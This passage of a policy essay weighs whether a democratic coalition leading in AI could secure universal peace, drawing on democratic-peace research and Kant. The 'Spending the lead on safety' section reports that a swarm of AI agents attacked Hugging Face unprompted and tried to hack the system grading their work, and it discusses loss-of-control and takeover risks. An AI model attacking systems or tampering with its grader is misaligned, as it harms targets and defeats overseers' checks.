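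Sharing is the hardest of these to combine with an AI lead. The more people who have access to a model, the easier it is for a foreign government to steal it or for a criminal to misuse it. Davidson expects companies and governments to restrict dangerous systems for this reason, which could leave a few hundred or a few thousand people in control of them. Giving congressional committees, courts and outside auditors access would be a reasonable compromise, since they could check what the government was doing without having copies of the model.

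### Amodei's limits on democratic governments

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that the world needs democracies armed with AI to fight autocracies, but that these democracies could turn on those they are supposed to protect, as an immune system can attack its own body. He adds that some democracies' safeguards against this are already eroding.

Amodei doubts that existing American law is enough to prevent domestic mass surveillance, one of his red lines. The government could probably record everything people say on street corners without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have listened to it all, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out how loyal most citizens were. He would support new civil liberties legislation or even a constitutional amendment.

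Amodei does not reject autonomous weapons or AI strategic advisers outright, because democracies may need both for defence. He mainly fears that too few people would have their "fingers on the button" of a drone army. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests giving a court or a legal review panel an off switch, training the weapons to seek out and obey lawful authority, or both. His proposed ban on using the weapons at home would ideally cover the police. His proposed limits on bulk analysis would stop agencies from buying people's data from private companies, and the right to AI advice he proposes would give people AI at least as capable as the government's.

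That right would help someone fighting a fine or the loss of a licence, but not someone who didn't know the government was watching. The off switch is a stronger protection, but a president could try to choose the people who hold it. Legislators and judges would have to impose most of these limits on an executive that was acquiring the means to intimidate them, so it would be much safer to do so before the technology is ready.

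Amodei's limits apply to AI companies too. In January he suggested that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let any one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to turn their products into propaganda. He warned that a company could brainwash its own users, and ranked AI companies fourth among the threats he listed, after non-democratic countries with large datacenters.

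### How democratic the United States is now

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so premise 5 (the leading states stay democratic) is mainly about the United States. V-Dem lowered the country's score on its liberal democracy index by 24 percent for 2025, and the country fell from 20th to 51st place. V-Dem's experts attributed much of the decline to weaker checks on the president, especially by Congress. The scores for elections changed little, partly because V-Dem updates many of them only in election years. Its next report will be the first to rate the midterm elections of November 2026.

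Three other ratings use different methods. Freedom House awards up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Polity focuses on how a country chooses its leaders and what limits their power. Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, asks several hundred colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100.

| Rating | United States | Category |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Down 24% in 2025 | Electoral democracy |
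| Freedom House | 94 in 2010, 84 for 2024, 81 for 2025 | Free |
| Polity | 5 in 2020, 8 in 2021 | No longer a democracy, by its 2025 announcement |
| Bright Line Watch | 67 in November 2024, 55 in February 2025 | None |

All of these measures depend on judgment. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng suggested that experts worldwide might have become more pessimistic without democracy getting much worse. They found hardly any global decline in democracy when they looked at facts that need little interpretation, such as how often governing parties lose elections. V-Dem researchers replied that they had found little sign of such a bias. Counting lost elections can also miss attacks on courts and the media, which may come years before a rigged vote.

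Simple facts make American democracy look healthier than its ratings suggest. For example, the president's party lost the elections for governor in Virginia and New Jersey in November 2025, and the winners took office. All four ratings still show that American democracy has weakened, though by different amounts. In 2020 the United States was just below the usual Polity threshold for democracy, so by that standard it and Canada were a mixed dyad (one democracy and one non-democracy), which the democratic peace does not cover.

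For the universal peace argument, the fall in the score matters more than its exact value. V-Dem's experts found weakening in the same checks that Amodei and Davidson rely on to restrain a government with powerful AI. The decline happened before AI could replace many soldiers or officials.

### Who would answer to whom

Members of Amodei's coalition would keep authority over their own affairs, but that might not mean much if one of them had nearly all the best AI. In Gultasli's interview, Davidson warns that the United States could come close to controlling frontier AI alone, and that access to it could become as essential to other countries' security as talented people are now. Japanese voters, for example, couldn't remove an American president or company board that decided to cut off the AI used by Japan's ministries and armed forces.

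Allies would have some power of their own. The Netherlands and Japan make equipment that chip factories can't easily replace, and could refuse to supply it. But withholding it would also damage the coalition's lead, and smaller members have no comparable leverage.

The companies' position is even less clear. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

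Either side could claim to be defending democracy. The president, unlike Anthropic's managers, had been elected, but the company was resisting powers that a president could use against voters. The dispute also shows that while having several suppliers protects a government from one company's secret loyalty, it lets a government look for a more compliant company when one refuses.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust entirely to either governments or companies. He wants more separation of power within companies. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is meant to hold the company to its mission, though its trustees don't answer to voters either.

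Amodei was asked on CBS in September whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said one government could abuse it just as easily as one company. He preferred some kind of oversight or joint governance by a combination of elected governments, which he said would take years to arrange. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, contrasts this with Amodei's forecast that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, the companies and Washington will have to share control under existing rules until joint governance is in place.

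### Tegmark's "suicide race"

All the dangers so far come from AI that does what somebody wants. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark objects that the leading democracies would lose control of the AI. If they race, China will race too, and both will neglect safety to get ahead. An ordinary arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but both sides lose a "suicide race" if either finishes, because neither can control what it has built. Tegmark thinks this is the likely result because companies are closer to building artificial general intelligence than to knowing how to align or control it. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

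In January 2026 Amodei rejected the idea that AI will inevitably seek power. He thought arguments for this assumed an AI that single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas real models have a wide range of humanlike motives. He still considered loss of control a real risk, because models behave unpredictably and some of their strange behaviour could be persistent and destructive.

How the risk affects the choice between racing and holding back depends on what China does. Suppose a world in which democracies lead and keep control of their AI is worth 100, one in which China leads and keeps control is worth 40, and one in which both sides hold back is worth 80. Losing control is worth nothing. Democracies have an 80 percent chance of winning a race, and *p* is the chance that whoever builds the AI loses control of it. A race is then worth

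$$(1-p)(0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 40) = 88(1-p)$$

| Chance of losing control (*p*) | Both race | Democracies stop, China continues | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84 | 38 | 80 |
| 30% | 62 | 28 | 80 |
| 60% | 35 | 16 | 80 |

With these invented values, a joint agreement beats racing once *p* is above 9 percent, but stopping alone is worse than racing in every row. Stopping alone could be better only if China became much more careful once it had no rival to beat, and even if China were perfectly careful, the outcome would be worth only 40. Tegmark's objection therefore strongly supports an agreement but only weakly supports a unilateral halt.

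Tegmark expects something like an agreement to emerge without much bargaining. Each country would adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals. They could build general AI only after giving quantitative evidence that it is safe, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. The United States and China would then have a reason to press other countries to adopt the same standards.

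According to Tegmark, tool AI would give people most of the medical and economic benefits they want from AI. But it would not remove the danger of a coup, because a surveillance system or drone army that always obeys is what a plotter needs. An AI that refuses unlawful orders is safer in this respect, but it has to judge which orders are lawful, and its mistakes would be another way for people to lose control.

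### Spending the lead on safety

The usual reply to Tegmark is that a country with a comfortable lead has time to stop and fix a dangerous model, while one that is only just ahead may fear that any delay will let its rival win. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in *Situational Awareness*, and the American developer in *AI 2027* can slow down because of its lead.

How much time a lead buys is easy to calculate. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *r* of its previous speed, while its rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after

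$$T = \frac{L}{1-r}$$

months. With a lead of seven months and progress at half speed, that is 14 months. In that time the leader makes seven months' worth of progress, so it has gained seven months for safety work. The gain is equal to the original lead whatever speed the leader chooses. The present lead of four months to a year would therefore buy four months to a year, and once the leader had spent it on safety, it would have no lead left to use as leverage over autocracies.

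The rival might also slow down if it had been learning from the leader's models or came to share the same worries. That would give the leader more time.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. In January he had dismissed stopping or even substantially slowing AI as untenable, but by September two developments had changed his mind about slowing it. Progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being told to, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

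His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts some coordination between companies. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones and find ways to check that everyone kept to it. Training would continue throughout, but companies would have to take enough time to make each model safe.

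Elon Musk responded that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026). But Trump rejected calls for more oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord had since advocated similar steps for the whole industry. He now proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable.

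Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies, in the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good objection to the voluntary first step, but it has less force against Amodei's later proposal for legislation, provided the law has evaluators report to someone who can stop a company.

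China's agreement may be harder to get. Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping the export controls that hold back China's AI companies. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States will have to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Davidson thinks China could gain from an agreement that gave it a larger role in governing powerful AI, and wants governments to prepare one before a crisis. If either is right, the safest way to slow down would probably require democracies to give up some of the advantage that was supposed to make the rest of the world democratic.

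### Whether anyone voted for it

On 25 November 2026, Amodei wrote that a constant theme of his essays was "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely replied that a legitimate process would start by asking whether to build AI that could replace people. Nobody had voted to build such AI, and Lovely doubted that any public would.

Amodei's earlier statements answer only part of the charge, because nothing in them would let voters decide against building powerful AI. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that representative governments might eventually have input into the constitution that guides Claude, though he wouldn't do this yet because legislation is so slow. In September he wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that slowing down would leave more time for public debate.

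A better defence is that voters rarely approve technologies in advance. Nobody held a referendum on electricity or the internet. Elected governments could have stopped AI companies and chose not to, and Trump, who won the 2024 election, openly opposed more oversight. But some AI developers believe they are risking human extinction, which the inventors of the internet did not, and few Americans can have voted for Trump mainly because of his AI policy.

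Polls suggest the public would like AI to develop more slowly. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC survey in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. This supports Amodei's call to slow down better than it supports Lovely's claim that voters would reject the whole project, since someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want it.

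An American vote would leave out most of the people affected. Citizens of Kenya or Portugal would have no say in it, although the coalition's AI could change their work, their security and their government. The roughly 6 billion people in autocracies would also have no say, even though the argument for universal peace depends on changing how all of them are governed.

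## Whether peace would hold if every state were a democracy

Even if democracy spread steadily and lasted, much of the benefit for peace would come late, because the democratic peace covers pairs of states. If *d* of the world's *n* states are democracies, the share of dyads in which both states are democracies is

$$\frac{d(d-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The table applies this to a world of 180 states, about as many as V-Dem counts.

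| Democracies | Two democracies | Mixed | Two autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| 90 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 135 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 162 | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Each new democracy forms a democratic dyad with every existing one, so the 91st adds 90 and the 180th adds 179. In a system of 180 states, when nine-tenths are democracies, 19 percent of all dyads still include at least one of the 18 remaining autocracies.

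The last autocracies might be in more danger than before. Fearon (2008), in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, argues that a democracy can have a reason to attack an autocracy, because conquering it would remove a threat and save money on defence. A coalition with much better AI might expect conquest to be cheap.

### War as democracy spreads

Findings about pairs of states don't apply directly to the whole world. Ray (1998), in *Does Democracy Cause Peace*, complained that discussions of democracy and war in the international system as a whole tended to overlook this problem.

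Suppose that two democracies never fight, and that a mixed dyad is twice as likely to fight as two autocracies. If *x* is the democratic share of states, the total amount of conflict is roughly proportional to

$$2 \times 2x(1-x) + (1-x)^2$$

Compared with a world without democracies, the level of violence is 1.33 times as high when a third of states are democracies, the same at two-thirds, and 0.37 times as high at nine-tenths. The spread of democracy could therefore make the world more violent for a long time before making it more peaceful, even if no type of dyad became more dangerous.

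Mitchell, Gates and Hegre (1999), in *Evolution in Democracy-War Dynamics*, studied how democracy and war affect each other across the international system. They thought that as democracies multiplied, war might increase at first and then decline past a threshold, and that the norms democracies follow with each other would become more common everywhere.

An ordinary regression estimates one effect for the whole period. They used a Kalman filter, which lets the effect change from year to year. In simplified form,

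$$W_t = \alpha + \beta_t D_t + e_t, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + v_t$$

Here *W* is the amount of war in year *t*, *D* is the level of democracy in the world, *β* is the effect of democracy in that year, and *e* and *v* are random. Mitchell and colleagues found that democratization reduced war and that this effect grew stronger over time.

The growing effect is encouraging, because it would have shrunk if democracy became less able to keep the peace as it spread. But trade and American power grew over the same period, and nuclear weapons appeared. The filter can track how the effect changed but not why. The study also found that democratization tends to follow war, which counts against the hope of reaching universal democracy peacefully.

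### Beyond the range of experience

By V-Dem's count, democracies have never made up more than about 53 percent of states, so any prediction about a fully democratic world extrapolates far beyond the data. Western Europe is the closest thing to a small-scale test. Every large state there has been a democracy since the 1970s and none has fought another, but for much of that time they shared a Soviet enemy and an American protector.

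Whether the pattern would continue depends on what causes it.

| Explanation for the democratic peace | If every state were a democracy |
|---|---|
| Leaders need time to win public support for a war, which gives diplomats time to settle the dispute | Would apply to every dyad |
| Democracies bring habits of compromise from domestic politics to their dealings with each other | Would apply to every dyad |
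| Conquest gains a democracy little | Would apply to every dyad |
| Democracies face the same autocratic enemies | Would disappear |
| A dominant power keeps order among the states that depend on it | Would last as long as its dominance |

Fearon offers a third explanation. A democracy that conquered another country and ruled its people without giving them political rights would no longer be a democracy, so citizens who want to keep their form of government have less to gain from expansion. This reasoning doesn't depend on there being an autocratic rival. But it doesn't explain why democracies would avoid fighting over a fishing ground or an uninhabited island, which a state can seize without acquiring new voters.

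### Peace without a common enemy

*Triangulating War* offers a theory of peace between democracies that depends on a common enemy. In this theory, two democracies fighting the same autocracy avoid fighting each other because a second conflict would divide their forces and help their opponent. The paper represents the deadly disputes in each year from 1816 to 2001 as a network, with a link between each pair of states in a dispute. Its statistical model includes two patterns. In the first, two states of one regime type fight a common enemy of the other type. In the second, those two states also fight each other.

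When the model omits these patterns, the coefficient for two democracies is −0.91, meaning they are less likely to fight than a mixed dyad. When the model includes them, the coefficient is +3.83. The paper concludes that the democratic peace is spurious. If so, a world without autocracies would lack the enemies that kept democracies from fighting each other.

The coefficient changed sign because it measures the difference between democratic and mixed dyads, and the baseline for mixed dyads fell from 0.65 to −4.07 when the model included the two patterns. Adding the coefficient to that baseline gives −0.26 before and −0.24 after, so the baseline for two democracies hardly moved. These sums ignore small changes in the other estimates, but they suggest that including the patterns mainly changes how the model explains fights between democracies and autocracies, which it now attributes to states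 joining each other's disputes. Neither pattern could occur in an all-democratic world, and the model would give every dyad there roughly the same low baseline that democratic dyads had both before and after the change.

In *Permanent Friends?*, Gartzke and Weisiger (2012) argue more directly that the peace could fade. In their view, a shared form of government draws states together mostly when it is unusual and under threat. As democracies become common, the threat recedes and they pay more attention to their differences over trade, religion or resources.

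In one simulation, each actor has a regime label and a position on some other issue, such as economics. Actors dislike those who differ from them, but the label counts for less as more actors share it. In each round, a randomly chosen actor conquers another and replaces its regime. When democracies made up between 3 and 46 percent of the actors, as in the historical data, two democracies fought in 0.57 percent of interactions, two autocracies in 0.83 percent and mixed pairs in 3.7 percent. Over the full range from 0 to 100 percent, pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies fought at practically the same rate. The simulation therefore produces something like the democratic peace without giving democracies any special quality. But it assumes that a shared label matters less when it is common, which is the main point in dispute.

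The historical test covers 634,684 dyad-years from 1816 to 2000, a dyad-year being one pair of states in one year. The outcome is the start of a militarized dispute, which may be only a threat. The main equation is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.255X + 1.704S - 0.513XS + \text{other factors}$$

where *p* is the probability of a dispute, *X* is the difference between the two states' regimes on a scale from 0 to 10, and *S* is the share of states that are democracies. For two full democracies, *X* is zero, so only the term 1.704*S* changes as democracy spreads.

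According to Gartzke and Weisiger, the yearly risk of a dispute between two democracies almost triples as *S* rises from 3 to 46 percent, reaching about 0.06 percent. The risk between a democracy and an autocracy falls to about 0.07 percent, so the two kinds of dyad end up nearly alike. If the same curve continued until every state was a democracy, the risk would increase by a further factor of

$$e^{1.704 \times 0.54} \approx 2.5$$

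Gartzke and Weisiger call such extrapolation speculative, though they consider the optimistic forecasts no less so.

There are two good reasons not to trust the curve that far. First, two equally autocratic states also have an *X* of zero, so the equation makes their risk rise with *S* as it does for democracies, even though the theory implies that autocracies should draw closer together as they become rarer. The estimate for democracies thus depends partly on how autocracies behaved. Second, when Gartzke and Weisiger add the calendar year to the equation, the *S* term on its own is no longer statistically significant. The gap between similar and mixed dyads still shrinks, but the rise in disputes between democracies, which matters most here, may reflect something else that changed over time.

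Other researchers have challenged the result. *Back to Kant*, by the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman, had earlier found the opposite trend, with conflict among democracies falling steadily over time. *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors* summarizes a reply in which Allan Dafoe, John Oneal and Bruce Russett reanalysed Gartzke and Weisiger's evidence and defended the original finding.

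A second exchange concerned the international system as a whole. Gartzke and Weisiger (2014), in *Under Construction*, argued that economic development and differences between regimes explain peace and conflict better than democracy does. Crescenzi and Kadera (2016), in *Built to last*, found errors in those tests. After correcting them, they found that a strong community of democracies reduces the outbreak of violence. They also argued that the variable for regime difference, properly interpreted, supports the claim that democracy reduces conflict between pairs of states.

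A simpler equation in *Permanent Friends?* shows how this is possible. If an autocracy scoring 0 faces a democracy scoring 10 and then becomes fully democratic, the lower of the two scores rises by ten points, which adds 0.38 to the log odds of a dispute. The difference between the scores falls by ten, which subtracts 1.09. The net change of −0.71 cuts the odds by about half, whether we attribute the reduction to democracy or to similarity.

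Mitchell and colleagues could be right that the spread of democracy reduces war even if democracies now have more minor disputes with each other. Relations between democracies and autocracies might have improved by more than relations among democracies worsened. If every state were a democracy, however, there would be no relations with autocracies left to improve.

### Great powers and trading blocs

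*Great Powers, Hierarchy, and Endogenous Regimes* (McDonald 2015) attributes the peace among democracies since the First World War to the settlements that great powers made. The winners of a major war shape other countries' governments, as in Gunitsky's theory of hegemonic shocks, and draw these countries into a hierarchy, in which weaker states accept the leadership of a stronger one. In this account, democracy and peace appear together because the same great power promoted both. In McDonald's tests, the link between democracy and peace varies substantially from one great-power order to another.

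The crisis between Greece and Turkey in January 1996 shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Both countries had elected governments, and both sent warships to a pair of uninhabited islets in the Aegean. American officials persuaded them to withdraw. A believer in the democratic peace could point out that two democracies avoided a war, but McDonald could reply that they shared a powerful ally that did not want one.

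Hierarchy probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. If Imai and Lo's ratio of 47 is right, it could do so only if no more than about 2 percent of democratic dyads lacked a shared protector. But Huntington counted 36 democracies in 1962, which form 630 dyads, and India, which had joined neither Cold War alliance, belonged to 35 of them, or nearly 6 percent. McDonald's explanation might account for more of the pattern in a comparison limited to neighbours, which would exclude pairs such as India and Costa Rica that were unlikely to fight anyway.

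If McDonald is right, an AI-empowered coalition could keep peace among all the states it dominated without making any of them democratic, but the peace might not outlast the coalition's dominance. Universal democracy would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for universal peace.

Trade and international organizations may also matter more than regime type. Cranmer, Menninga and Mucha (2014), in *Kantian Fractionalization Predicts the Conflict Propensity of the International System*, mapped the ties states had through trade, shared membership of international organizations, and shared democracy in each year from 1949 to 2000. They then measured how far these ties divided the world into groups with many links inside them and few between them. Greater division correlated with more violent disputes the next year, at 0.69. Shared democracy contributed little, if anything, to predicting disputes.

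The study has only about fifty yearly observations, and both division and conflict followed trends that other events could have caused. But Cranmer and colleagues found that past division predicted later conflict, while past conflict did not predict later division, which makes it less likely that fighting simply broke up trade. The finding also suggests that how a coalition promotes democracy could affect whether peace holds. If export controls split the world into American and Chinese trading blocs, and the split outlasted the autocracies, the new democracies would start out in a divided trading system.

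### A simulation of democracy's spread

Most of these studies take each state's regime as given and examine which states fight each other. In *Conquest and Regime Change*, Cederman and Gleditsch (2004) used a computer simulation to study how democracy could spread from a few states to about half the world while wars also changed borders.

The simulated states occupy territory on a grid, and only a few are democracies at the start. A strong state can conquer a weaker one, so regimes spread or disappear partly through natural selection. States can also change regime without war. An autocracy's chance of becoming democratic depends on how many of its immediate neighbours are democracies, and a similar rule applies to democracies becoming autocratic. Cederman and Gleditsch fitted the rule to historical data and found that the chance of becoming democratic stays low while few neighbours are democracies,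 climbs steeply in the middle of the range, and then levels off.

An invented version of the curve shows when democracy would take over. Let *s* be the democratic share of a state's neighbours, and let an autocracy's chance of becoming democratic within a decade be

$$f(s) = \frac{s^2}{s^2+(1-s)^2}$$

Suppose an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy, *f*(*s*), depends on the share *s* of its neighbours that are democracies. The chance is 10 percent when a quarter of them are democracies, 50 percent at half, and 90 percent at three-quarters. Suppose also that a democracy's chance of failing is 1 − *f*(*s*), so it is 90 percent when only a quarter of its neighbours are democracies. If regimes are scattered evenly, democracy shrinks when its share is below half and spreads when it is above half. But a few democracies next to each other can survive in a mostly autocratic world, because each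 has mainly democratic neighbours.

Such a cluster still has to survive conquest. Suppose each democracy has a strength of 1 and a neighbouring autocracy has a strength of 3. The autocracy can defeat four democracies one at a time, but not if all four fight together. *Modeling the Democratic Peace as a Kantian Selection Process* (Cederman, 2001) explored ways for democracies to recognize reliable partners and cooperate with them. In the 2004 simulation, Cederman and Gleditsch found that democracy grew as it has in history only if states could change their regimes and democracies practised collective security, treating an attack on one as an attack on all.

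This supports the part of Amodei's strategy in which democracies defend each other, and it suggests that a coalition would do better to start with autocracies that already have democratic neighbours. It is much weaker evidence about a world in which every state is a democracy. The simulation assumes that democracies cooperate, and it reproduces the growth of democracy up to about half of all states, so it can't show whether democracies would keep cooperating if no autocracies were left.

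### Violence that would remain

The democratic peace concerns only war between states, and ending such war would still leave a great deal of killing within them. Sri Lanka held competitive elections during most of its civil war, which lasted from 1983 to 2009 and killed tens of thousands of people. Mexico, also an electoral democracy for much of this century, had more than 30,000 homicides a year for several years after 2018, many of them committed by criminal organizations.

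Democracy can't always settle the disputes behind civil wars, because voting requires prior agreement on who belongs to the electorate. In 1918 most Irish constituencies elected candidates who wanted independence from Britain, while most of those in the north-east elected candidates who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. Each side could claim a majority by choosing a different boundary, and more democracy would not have settled which boundary to use.

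Whether a war counts as civil or interstate depends partly on whether other states recognize both sides. If Britain and France had recognized the Confederacy during the American Civil War, which killed more than 600,000 soldiers, researchers would have had to decide whether a state with elections and four million slaves was a democracy. The record of peace between democracies might have depended on their answer. A universal democratic peace would also have to survive new secessions, each of which would create a young state in political transition, and some studies find that such transitions make war more likely.

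### Peace kept by overwhelming force

An AI-empowered coalition might stop wars between the world's democracies simply by being able to defeat anyone who started one. That peace would be real and could save lives, but it would depend on the coalition's power rather than on elections.

Statistics on war could not show the difference, because a weak state that expects to lose may not fight at all. In May 1940 Britain occupied Iceland, a neutral country with an elected parliament, to keep Germany from using it. The Icelandic government protested but did not resist, so the occupation does not count as a war between democracies. The greater the coalition's advantage, the more often its members could use force against other democracies without starting a war.

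A better test is whether democracies would stay at peace if the enforcer withdrew. This partly happened in Europe. The United States cut its troops there from more than 300,000 in the late 1980s to about a third as many by the mid-1990s, and the Soviet threat vanished. Most Western European governments cut their military spending, and France and Germany did not begin preparing to fight each other. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that Europe's powers would return to their old rivalries if both superpowers left. The continued peace is evidence that democracies need neither a common enemy nor a large occupying force to stay at peace, although the United States never left completely, and Russia later became a common enemy again.

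## A federation of free states as the end point

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that free states could keep the peace without a dominant power by forming a league. Its members would renounce war on each other but keep their sovereignty. This pacific federation would grow outwards from one strong republic, much as Amodei wants a coalition to grow outwards from the democracies that lead in AI. The two plans differ most in how they treat countries that stay out.

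### Kant's articles of peace

The essay takes the form of a peace treaty. Six preliminary articles forbid practices that lead to war, and three definitive articles set out the conditions for lasting peace.

Kant's first definitive article requires every state to have a republican constitution. His republic has equal citizens under common laws, a representative system, and an executive separate from the legislature. He used "democracy" to mean a system in which everyone both makes the laws and carries them out, and he rejected it because the majority can then act against anyone who disagrees. Most of today's democracies would count as republics in his sense.

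Kant expected republics to be peaceful because citizens would have to fight the wars they agreed to, pay for them and repair the damage. He thought a monarch who treats the state as personal property could start a war for amusement, because it would not interrupt his feasts or hunts. This argument implies that republics avoid war with everyone, whereas the democratic peace holds only between democracies. It also assumes that wars hurt voters, which would be less true if drones did the fighting and AI-driven growth covered the expense.

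Kant's second definitive article bases international law on a federation of free states. The third gives foreigners only a right to hospitality. A country may turn visitors away unless doing so would cause their death, but it may not treat peaceful visitors as enemies. Kant kept the right narrow because European traders had abused it. In India they brought in troops on the pretext of setting up trading posts, and he thought China and Japan had been wise to restrict such guests. He might therefore have accepted China's right to keep out foreign AI services. But he wanted to protect peoples from conquest, and Chinese censorship mainly shields the government from its own people.

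Two of the preliminary articles would constrain an AI coalition more directly. The fifth bans forcible interference in another state's constitution and government. Kant argued that bad government in one country does not injure its neighbours and may even teach them what to avoid. He thought that intervening in an unfinished internal struggle violates the people's rights and makes every state's independence less secure. He allowed outsiders to help one side if the state had already split into two parts that each claimed the whole, but not before. The sixth article bans wartime methods that would destroy trust between enemies, including assassination and inciting treason.

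Kant gave states time to abolish their standing armies, but he wanted them to obey the fifth and sixth articles immediately. The fifth would rule out most attempts to impose democracy. Since the sixth forbids inciting treason even in war, Kant would presumably also have opposed Amodei's proposal to weaken autocracies from within, at least if it meant turning officials against their government.

### A powerful republic at the centre

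Kant thought his federation was achievable. If "a powerful and enlightened people" happened to form a republic, other states could join it in a federation, which would gradually spread as more states joined in the same way. This is the closest he comes to Amodei's strategy.

Kant's league offers its members security for their own freedom and does not aim to acquire power. Amodei wants the coalition to become more and more attractive to join, and "less and less attractive to be outside". Deliberately making non-members worse off puts pressure on them, even though refusing to sell chips to a country is not forcible interference in its constitution. A country whose hospitals already ran on the coalition's AI could hardly treat losing it as an ordinary commercial decision. Kant also noticed that other states would see a large hoard of money as a threat and attack first, if they could tell its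 size. An AI lead might cause the same fear.

Some of Kant's own remarks seem to support pressuring autocracies to join a coalition. In a footnote, he writes that a neighbour who shares no laws with me is a constant threat, so I may require him either to join me under common laws or to leave my vicinity. He also says that states can and ought to demand such an arrangement from each other. But he then says that states, unlike individuals without a government, have outgrown this kind of coercion because they already have laws of their own.

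Kant probably had revolutionary France in mind as the powerful republic. In *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld describes the passage as a rosy view of French conquests. The Dutch experience shows how badly such a plan can go. In January 1795, Dutch revolutionaries took power with the help of a French army and founded the Batavian Republic. A treaty that May required them to pay France 100 million guilders and support 25,000 French soldiers. Napoleon ended the French republic when he became emperor in 1804, replaced the Dutch one with a kingdom under his brother in 1806, and annexed the country in 1810. Members of an AI coalition would run a similar risk if its leading state stopped being a democracy.

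### Why Kant settled for a league

People escape violence by accepting a common government, so by the same reasoning states should form a world republic. Kant says reason requires this, but he settles for what he calls a "negative surrogate", a league that tries to prevent war without being able to force anyone. He says this is because states do not want a world republic. He admits that war could break out again at any time.

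Kant also feared a "universal monarchy", in which one state absorbs all the others. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world empire would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He thought separate states were better, even at the risk of war. AI surveillance might let such an empire stay despotic without ever collapsing.

Kleingeld argues that Kant never gave up the ideal of a world federation with enforceable laws. On her reading, his league of states is the first stage on the way to that federation, which states have to enter voluntarily. Many other readers think Kant contradicted himself by giving up the ideal because states didn't like it.

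Kleingeld's argument depends on a difference between people and states. In Kant's view, people without a government gain from almost any government, even a despotic one. States already have laws, and some protect their citizens well. If states could force each other into a federation, the strongest would set the terms and might destroy better institutions than their own. Kleingeld applies this even to republics that want to force a dictatorship to join for the good of its people. The people may want to be rid of the dictator without wanting to join this particular federation, and forcing them in would take the decision away from them.

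The league would give states a permanent place to settle disputes. With fewer wars, governments could spend more on education and political reform, and better-governed states would start fewer wars. Eventually peoples might agree on enough principles to choose common laws. Kant once expected this to take thousands of years, which makes his plan hard to combine with any strategy that must work before an AI lead runs out. In a later book he doubted that anyone could govern a world state, but concluded that states had a duty to keep approaching the ideal.

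Katz (2018), in *Kant's 'Bund'*, disputes one part of Kleingeld's account. Kleingeld holds that Kant favoured a coercive federation in a 1784 essay and later changed his mind, while Katz argues that Kant meant a voluntary one all along. Both agree that the league Kant proposed in 1795 was voluntary.

A voluntary league may be too weak to matter. Kleingeld quotes the writer Friedrich Gentz, who objected in 1800 that a free treaty lasts only while no member has both the will and the power to break it. Japan and Germany, for example, announced in 1933 that they were leaving the League of Nations. Kleingeld replies that the wars a league prevents or shortens are much harder to see than its failures. This is a fair defence of leagues in general, but Gentz's objection is stronger against a coalition in which one member has most of the best AI, because that member would always have the power to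 break the treaty.

Universal democracy would not make a common court unnecessary. Kant thought that even people who love justice need a judge, since each sees a dispute from one side, and Kleingeld applies the same reasoning to states. Gartzke and Weisiger's contested estimates give an idea of how busy the court might be. They put the yearly risk of a militarized dispute between two democracies at about 0.06 percent. If all 179 countries in V-Dem's count were democracies and the risk stayed the same, there would be about

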